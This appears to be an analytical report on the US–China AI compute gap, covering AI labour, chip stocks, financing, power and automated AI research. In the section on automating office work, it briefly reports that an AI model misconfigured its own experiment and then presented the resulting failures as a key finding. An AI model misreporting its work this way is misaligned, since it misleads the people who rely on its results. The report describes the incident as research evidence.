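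Access to rented AI workers can end suddenly, as it did when Anthropic switched off its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, though Anthropic later restored it. IAPS compares compute to oil, and the comparison works well here because Japan could import oil until the United States imposed its embargo in 1941.

China is the least able to rely on imported compute. Washington could probably deny it most of the world's large-scale cloud compute, and Chinese privacy law already makes foreign hosting awkward for some uses. So China's own chips come close to setting the size of its AI workforce. For an American ally, domestic chips mostly determine how secure its AI workforce is rather than how large.

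### Can current agents replace workers?

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do. The Remote Labor Index tests how many tasks that is. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

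*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

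Failed attempts also use compute, so these rates affect the cost of an AI worker. The average project was worth $600, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At 15.8 percent, a model that spent the full $150 every time would cost about $950 per accepted project, and a professional would be cheaper. At 41.3 percent, the cost would be about $360.

Success rates also affect the gap between countries. Suppose the follower in the table had only the best model of mid-2026 while the leader had Fable 5.2, and each attempt took the same compute. The leader would complete 18 acceptable projects for each one the follower completed, instead of seven. A lag of a few months matters this much only while success rates are low and rising fast. Once both countries' models passed 90 percent, the ratio would fall back towards 7:1.

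Adding chips can make an AI workforce larger, but it does not give the workforce skills that its models lack. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that took humans longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

Office work shows a similar pattern. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do, including research planning and graphic design. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. One model set a limit too low in its own experiment, causing 22 percent of the runs to return no answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding. A November follow-up,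 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer or competing models met the standard for employees either.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that most jobs involve much more than such tasks. So at present, most of a country's AI workers are closer to fast assistants than to replacements. Heim's proportional claim is a forecast, though the jump from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year makes it much more plausible than when he wrote.

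### What is an extra AI worker worth?

Even capable AI workers need capital, such as factories and power plants. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models output as Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is technology, K is capital, L is human labour and M is machine labour. If K stays fixed, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less output than the one before.

In the table's median case, if each country also has 100 million human workers and the same capital, the leader has 205 million workers, human and AI, and the follower has 115 million. If output rises with the 0.6 power of labour, a conventional assumption, the leader produces only about 1.4 times as much as the follower, despite having seven times as many AI workers. If both AI workforces grew a hundredfold, people would be a small share of each country's workforce. The leader would then produce about three times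 as much if capital stayed fixed, and 6.6 times as much if capital grew in proportion to labour. A compute gap may therefore have little effect on total output while AI workers are few, but a large effect once they outnumber people.

That assumes AI can do every job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that automating physical work may take several orders of magnitude more compute than automating office work. People might then keep doing essential physical jobs for a long time, and a country with millions of AIs working as engineers would still have to wait for its factories to build what they design. China is better placed here because it leads in many kinds of advanced manufacturing.

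Old software and inaccessible data are a smaller obstacle. The blogger who counted digital employees thinks those with direct access to files and programs can produce 10 to 100 times as much code and documentation as an unaided person. Those that have to click through ordinary desktop software need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person. A country whose firms had modernised their systems could get more work from fewer chips.

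Managers may be the hardest input to expand. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that growth becomes limited by people's capacity to check what agents have done. Suppose each country has 10 million people qualified to check AI work, and each can supervise five AI workers. The leader could use only 50 million of its 105 million AI workers, while the follower could use all 15 million, so the leader's advantage would fall from 7:1 to 3.3:1.

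AI could do some of the checking. The Center for AI Safety got better results when a second agent criticised the first one's work and sent it back. But its AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while its human judges had accepted 6.25 percent. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to deploy unchecked agents anyway, because the firms keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. A shortage of managers would then limit the leader's extra AI workers less, but some of those workers' measured output would be work that nobody should have accepted.

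## Can capital and revenue keep the gap growing?

A lead in AI workers depends on a lead in chips, which someone has to keep paying for. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop like Egan's that could supply the money, in which better models bring in revenue and the revenue buys more compute. If the loop runs faster in the United States than in China, the ratio of US to Chinese chip stocks will grow even without export controls.

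### The loop in the United States and in China

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August. The total is a little inflated because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This accounting difference doesn't explain why revenue grew to 3.5 times its starting level in eight months.

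Revenue has not covered costs so far at Anthropic or at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that each company spent more on compute than on everything else combined. Their total expenses were two to three times their revenue, so investors had to pay the difference.

Cloud companies buy most of the chips and rent many of them to AI developers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of that went to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimates that these four companies and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

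Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts Chinese investment in AI infrastructure at $139 billion in 2026, against about $800 billion for American data centres. The revenue gap is wider, at about ten to one by Epoch AI's estimate. China's six leading AI firms earn only about $11 billion a year from AI. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* notes that the figures for the two biggest, ByteDance and Alibaba, mainly cover paid access to models and leave out other AI-related business. Chinese prices are also lower, partly because anyone can host an open-weight model, so the revenue gap overstates the gap in use.

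American spending is not growing faster than Chinese spending. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI investment to grow 103 percent in 2026 and 39 percent in 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies growing 87 percent in 2026, from $416 billion to $777 billion, and 42 percent in 2027, to about $1.1 trillion. The two series cover slightly different things, but they suggest that the ratio of American to Chinese spending is holding at about 6:1. The ratio in chips could still rise, because a dollar buys less computing power in China.

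Compute denial interrupts the Chinese loop by making it harder for companies to turn money into chips. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capex fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Chinese investment doubled in 2026 as domestic chip supply rose and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. Chip supply therefore seems to have limited China more than money did in 2025, although Rhodium Group thinks money now limits it too.

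### How quickly a lead in chips wears off

Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold yearly growth. At that rate, if the world adds 100 units of capacity this year, it added 40 last year, 16 the year before, and so on, for a total of about 167. This year's additions are 60 percent of all the capacity ever installed, and this year's and last year's additions together are 84 percent.

If additions grow by a factor of g each year, the total a year ago was 1/g of today's total, so:

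share of capacity less than one year old = 1 − 1/g

share of capacity less than n years old = 1 − 1/gⁿ

A country that started with no chips and matched the leader's purchases would have 60 percent of the leader's stock after one year and 84 percent after two. China already has about a seventh of the American stock, so if it matched American purchases it would reach 66 percent after one year and 86 percent after two.

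If a country is shut out for a year, its stock of chips stays the same while the leader's grows 2.5-fold, so a 7:1 gap becomes 17.5:1. If the country then resumes buying a seventh as many chips as the leader, the gap shrinks to about 9:1 after one year and to less than 8:1 after two. The effect of a ban wears off about as fast as a head start does, so a government that wants to hold a rival back has to keep the ban in place.

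All this depends on fast growth.

| Yearly growth in additions | Capacity under 1 year old | Capacity under 2 years old | Years of matching the leader's purchases needed to reach 90% of its stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× (the rate in 2023) | 83% | 97% | 1.3 |
| 2.5× (the rate since 2024) | 60% | 84% | 2.5 |
| 1.5× | 33% | 56% | 5.7 |
| 1.2× | 17% | 31% | 12.6 |

A stock of chips could protect its owner for more than ten years only if growth fell to about the rate in the bottom row. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

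A stock of chips loses value for running AI agents even faster than these figures suggest, because newer chips also have better memory and better links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic. At 4.6-fold growth, 78 percent of the capacity is less than a year old.

Matching the leader's purchases in 2027 would cost China about $1.1 trillion, which is more than 5 percent of its economy and almost six times the $193 billion that Rhodium Group expects it to spend. The chips would also be hard to find. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly twice what all Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

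A smaller rise is easier to achieve. A Gulf state with the right licences could spend around $100 billion a year to buy a tenth of the world's new chips for two years, and end up with 8.4 percent of the world's stock.

Chips also age. Google, as quoted by Fitzgerald, gives its servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, since they hardly matter while growth is fast. With 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than six years old make up 0.4 percent of all chips ever installed, but with 1.2-fold growth they make up a third.

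If sales stopped growing and every chip lasted six years, the leader would have to replace a sixth of its stock every year to keep it constant. A country that could buy no chips would lose half of its stock in three years. Denial would therefore still widen the gap after the boom ended, though more slowly.

### Electricity and memory

American developers are short of electricity. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and fall 70 gigawatts short. Gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear plants at the data centres would cut the shortfall to 33 gigawatts.

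If a third of the planned American capacity never opened and China's plans went ahead, a 7:1 lead would shrink to less than 5:1. That is probably close to the worst case for the United States, because developers are finding ways around the grid and can also build abroad. In Mississippi, xAI has installed eight generators made from aircraft engines. *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (Chacko, 2026) reports that the United States has 378 gigawatts of gas power under development, and that a shortage of turbines is pushing developers towards engines that pollute more but arrive sooner. Developers can afford such expensive power because delay costs more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre loses about $10 billion in revenue for every quarter it opens late.

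China has plenty of power. *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that China added about 550 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States added 53. Much of the Chinese total is solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, so the difference in usable electricity is smaller than ten to one, though still very large. According to the newsletter ruima, China has added at least twenty times the power that its AI sector will need over the next five years.

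Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that this expansion could help China narrow the AI gap. It clearly helps in one way, by giving China enough power to run inefficient chips. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, a million H100e need about 2.1 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. By the same calculation, China could already power many times more chips than it has, so more power stations will not narrow the gap until it can get the chips.

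DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the United States will keep a substantial lead in data-centre capacity through 2030, despite the power problem.

Memory is scarce for everyone. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites the investment bank Jefferies as saying that DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, has only three global suppliers left and that shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices. When memory costs more, each dollar of capex buys less compute, so the world's stock grows more slowly. This probably does not help China catch up, because American companies can outbid most other buyers and US rules keep China from buying the high-bandwidth memory that its own chipmakers need.

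### Cash and investors' patience

The big cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. Epoch AI calculated that their capital spending was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow (the cash the business brings in before investment) about 23 percent. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

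The forecast was about right. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in that quarter. Over the previous twelve months, these three and Microsoft had $62 billion in cash left after capex, down 70 percent from a year earlier. To keep increasing their spending at this pace, the companies will have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

Shareholders have started to object, though not to every company. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13 percent in one day in October 2026, their worst one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. They fell partly because growth in its search business had slowed. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent the same week on strong cloud growth, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.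 Investors seem willing to wait if they can see revenue coming.

Lenders have been more generous. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75 percent interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. Another $15.2 billion in loans is paying for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

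Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for the next year or two. But Broadcom and Google guarantee these debts because they profit from the boom, so a slump would weaken both the guarantors and the borrower at once.

Chinese companies have the same cash problem. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capex rose 75 percent in the second quarter while its profit fell 75 percent. Chinese AI firms have not yet turned to bonds. They rely on bank loans and share sales, so a fall in the stock market could hurt them badly.

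China also has state money. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* traces its growing role to the retreat of foreign investors, whose share of Chinese venture-capital deals by value fell from 54.8 percent in 2018 to roughly 20 percent in 2023. State funds now provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a news report on Rhodium Group's research. In chips and servers, state-linked investors provide 47 percent, and banks, mostly state-owned, provide another 14 percent.

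A government can keep investing through a slump that drives private investors away, so the gap would narrow if American investment collapsed and Beijing's did not. But American spending in 2027 would have to fall more than 80 percent below forecast to match China's. Rhodium Group also expects extra state money to go mainly to chipmaking rather than to AI developers. State finance is therefore mostly aimed at raising China's future chip output and does little to increase the number of chips it can buy today.

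### When AI spending becomes a large part of the economy

Even patient investors cannot increase their spending by 70 percent a year for long. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You puts AI capital spending at almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of American output.

You points out that the leading developers have some room to grow before they reach this limit. OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Until then they can take chips from other users, so the best American models could keep getting more compute for a while even if total growth slowed.

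Once that room is gone, they can quadruple their compute each year only if the world's supply grows as fast. By You's calculation, capex would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of today's world output. He thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

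Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. Vanguard charts a consensus forecast that cloud companies' capex will stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. But such forecasts have recently been far too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

But if the analysts are right this time, the American lead becomes easier to challenge. Compute per dollar has historically risen about 30 percent a year, so with flat spending, about a third of the world's compute at the end of 2030 would be less than a year old. A rival would need longer to overturn the lead, but the amount it had to spend each year would stop rising. If Chinese investment kept growing at the 39 percent forecast for 2027, it would reach about $520 billion in 2030, and the spending ratio would fall from 6:1 to just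 over 2:1. China would still need someone to sell it the chips, or factories able to make them.

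## Could automated AI research make a compute lead grow by itself?

If data-centre spending levels off, China may narrow the gap in chips, but the gap in AI capability could still widen. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI. If they came to do nearly all of it, a country with more chips could run more of them as researchers. The better algorithms they developed would let the same chips run still more researchers, so a fixed lead in chips would produce a growing lead in capability.

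### How the loop works

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, defines the gain in effective compute between two models as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the compute, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result, effective compute grew fourfold.

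A developer uses some of its research chips to run AI agents that propose ideas, write code and analyse results, and the rest to run the experiments that test those ideas. If an experiment leads to a method that halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, the developer can run twice as many agents on the same chips and have them look for the next improvement.

Each improvement will probably be harder to find than the last, because researchers tend to pursue the easy ideas first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the feedback loop from automated AI research could be strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns. Progress would then keep speeding up even if nobody added any chips.

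A standard growth model from economics makes the condition exact. Let A be the efficiency of a country's software, with today's level set at 1, and let C be its research compute. If AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A × C, and:

growth rate of A = k × (A × C) × A^(−1/r) = k × C × A^(1 − 1/r)

Here k is a constant, and A^(−1/r) represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. At r = 1 the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and efficiency grows at a steady rate. At r = 2 progress accelerates, and each doubling takes about 70 percent as long as the one before. At r = 0.5 progress slows, and each doubling takes twice as long.

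Eth and Davidson think r could well be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden build a fuller model that adds the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and a limit to how efficient software can get. Both papers rely heavily on the same estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they aren't independent measurements of r. The estimates also come from a time when people did the research, and r might be different for AI researchers.

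### Two countries that differ only in compute

Suppose two countries are identical except that the leader has seven times as much research compute as the follower. AI does all the research in both, and neither learns anything from the other. If the leader's first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the follower's takes 42 months.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for the leader to reach 4 times today's efficiency | 18 | 12 | 10 |
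| Months for the follower to reach 4 times today's efficiency | 126 | 84 | 72 |
| Leader's efficiency after 18 months | 4.0 | 8.0 | 68 |
| Follower's efficiency after 18 months | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Leader's advantage in effective compute after 18 months | 20:1 | 42:1 | 360:1 |

The lead grows in every column, including the one where progress fades. In this model the follower takes seven times as long as the leader to reach any given level, whatever r is, but the value of r determines how large the advantage becomes. At r = 0.5 the advantage in effective compute never passes 49:1, while at r = 1 it has no ceiling. At r = 2 the leader's efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months, so a realistic model needs a limit on efficiency. Once the leader got close to that limit, its software would stop improving and the follower's would slowly catch up. The advantage would then fall back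 to 7:1, the ratio of the leader's chips to the follower's.

The table probably overstates the lead, partly because seven times as many researchers don't make seven times as much progress. They duplicate each other's work, and copies of one AI model may do so more than people do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned in September 2026 that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models. If sevenfold effort made research only 2.6 times as fast (the square root of seven), the follower in the middle column would reach fourfold efficiency in 32 months instead of 84.

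Whether the follower can copy matters more. Suppose it gets each of the leader's discoveries six months late and makes none of its own. At r = 1, the leader's software is always twice as efficient as the follower's, and the gap stops growing. At r = 0.5, the leader is a third ahead after 18 months, and its advantage keeps shrinking. At r = 2, it is 12 times ahead, and its advantage is still growing. So if the follower can copy, the loop widens the gap only when r is above 1, and only until the leader runs out of improvements.

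### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

The formula above counts only researchers, but they also need chips to test their ideas. A more general version combines research labour, L, with experiment compute, K:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily research labour and experiment compute can replace each other. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while experiment compute stays the same. If labour is a perfect substitute for compute (ρ = 1), research effort rises 5.5-fold. In the middle case (Cobb-Douglas, ρ close to 0), it rises 3.2-fold. If labour is a poor substitute (ρ = −1), it rises only 1.8-fold, and even an unlimited number of researchers could not more than double it.

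In the Cobb-Douglas case, better software multiplies the researchers but not the experiments, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2, instead of 1. In a summary with the same title as their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher, the threshold returns to 1.

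A shortage of experiment compute slows the loop for everyone, but it doesn't help the follower. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a country with a seventh of the leader's experiment compute needs seven times the leader's research labour to keep up. While people do most of the research, a country with many good engineers can make up some of the difference. Once AI does most of it, research labour also requires chips, so the follower loses its best substitute for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) likewise expects AI to design its own successor only "given enough compute".

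Other parts of the job can also hold research back. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considers work that involves coding and other tasks in fixed proportions. If engineers spent half their time coding, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produced. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Either AI has also sped up their other work or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code was, but code output alone can't show which.

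### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on the loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount.

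Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Part of the acceleration is not visible from outside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Recent internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

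METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks also mostly test tasks with clear right answers, so progress on other work could be slower.

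METR's finding makes it likely that AI already speeds up AI research substantially. It doesn't establish that r is above 1, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Showing that would require a developer whose progress kept accelerating while its stock of chips stayed constant, and no leading developer is in that position. Data on how much compute goes to experiments would help, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute.

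Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. She notes that the faster progress came from software, while training compute grew at about its old rate. For total progress to double, algorithms must therefore have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, research labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, so her final estimate is about tenfold.

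Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's answer. But people often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. If labour substitutes poorly for compute, it may be that no increase in labour would be enough.

### Anthropic's threshold and the shortened forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, meeting it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather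 than what it had observed in current ones.

The statement is therefore a forecast by people who can see the internal data. It adds little to METR's measurement, though it suggests that Anthropic expects the acceleration to last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had crossed the early warning threshold sooner, with its models of mid-July.

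On the same day as the amended filing, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's numbers, with no new observations of their own, to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

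They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They base the new forecast on several estimates. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of how much faster they now work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

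The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of them use data from Anthropic. The group hasn't worked out why its model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues had reported in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they were somewhat more confident in forecasts that had barely changed. The new dates could prove just as unreliable, and could be either too early or too late. But several people who follow the field closely had also expected less acceleration than METR found, which is a reason to take the possibility that r is above 1 more seriously than a year ago.

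### From one company's speed-up to a national lead

METR's estimate that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 is based only on Anthropic's models. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. If both numbers are right, Anthropic gains on the average developer each year by at least as much progress as used to take half a year. But METR says the difference may instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

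Nobody has published a comparable assessment of a Chinese developer. Chinese companies can also use AI agents for research, and a country with fewer chips can still use AI to improve AI, only more slowly. Automation may also help it copy rivals, because an agent that can do research can test a rumour about a rival's method, or rebuild the method from a few published hints, faster than a human team.

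Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So the company evidently believes that rivals could use its methods, and it's trying to lengthen the delay before they copy them. A few years ago, American companies published much of their research. If they now keep their most valuable discoveries secret, a six-month copying delay could become a year or more.

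Theft could undo that lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company built one soon, and perhaps the finished model's weights too. To use the recipe, China would still need enough chips for the training run. With the weights, it could skip that run, and its capability lag could drop to almost nothing overnight. But China would still have to run the model on about a seventh of America's compute, so it would have far fewer automated researchers, and the feedback loop would start again with America ahead.

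A capability lag measured from public models might miss much of the lead that automated research creates. If American companies keep their best models for internal research, a Chinese model could match everything on the market and still trail the models designing the next generation. Public models could also overstate the American lead, since Chinese developers may hold models back too.

The leader might also slow down on purpose. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because it expects companies to lose control of systems that improve themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of development. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the lead would shrink no matter how high r was.

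### Will institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving fast and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they doubt that AI will transform society as quickly as these forecasts suggest, because they think people and organisations will limit the pace. A new drug, for example, must still go through clinical trials that take years.

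They also doubt that AI can yet do the research by itself. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Those agents are older than the models available in November 2026, and the group plans to repeat the test. AI research may also suit agents better than most sciences do, because a developer can often check an idea by training a small model and looking at its score.

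Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process much. He says AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If that work remains a bottleneck, adding chips will help the leader less than the growth model implies. The acceleration Anthropic measured is some evidence against him, at least for progress on benchmarks.

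Kapoor and colleagues' argument is stronger for the gap in outcomes than for the gap in ability. Suppose automated research puts American models two years ahead of Chinese ones, but hospitals and factories take ten years to reorganise around either. For most of that decade, an American factory might gain more from a manager who knows how to use last year's model than from access to this year's. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would let other countries begin the same reorganisation without leading the research. AI research has fewer such obstacles, since a developer can change its own methods without waiting for a regulator. The ability gap could therefore open quickly, but a follower might have years to close it before it affected national income, though perhaps less time before it affected military power.

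## How fast do better algorithms bring frontier abilities within smaller budgets?

How long a follower needs to catch up depends largely on how quickly the compute required for a given ability falls. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and conclude that falling costs give small developers the abilities that large ones used to have, but that the large ones usually keep their lead.

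### The access effect and the performance effect

A given ability costs less each year because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford that ability, from a performance effect, in which a developer can train a better model each year on the same budget.

One illustration compares a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain new ability. After one round of efficiency gains the large company can, after a second the smaller company can, and after a third the individual can. By then the large company has used the same gains to train a much better model, so all three have improved but remain in the same order.

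The illustration assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets new methods at once, and that nobody can use a model trained by someone else. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and kept many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But followers can download open-weight models, which narrows the lead. For a country under compute denial, the access effect comes mainly from algorithms, because it can't freely buy the newest chips.

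### How long the follower waits

Suppose a leader uses an amount of compute C to train the first model with some ability, and a follower has only C/R. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, the same ability needs C/gᵗ after t years. The follower can train its own version once that has fallen to C/R, so:

t = ln R / ln g

Much of the literature uses a g of about 2.8. At that rate, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute waits 1.9 years. Several years of a complete ban on chip sales might produce an R of 25, and the follower would then wait 3.1 years. The compute gap would be more than three times as wide, but the wait only 1.2 years longer.

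If both budgets stay constant, the follower waits equally long for every new ability, so it never catches up. If both budgets grow 2.5-fold a year, the wait at a 7:1 ratio shrinks to one year, because the follower gains from extra chips as well as from better methods. But if only the leader's budget grows at that rate, the follower falls almost another eleven months behind every year. Denial therefore lengthens the capability lag much more when it stops the follower's compute from growing than when it only keeps that compute below the leader's.

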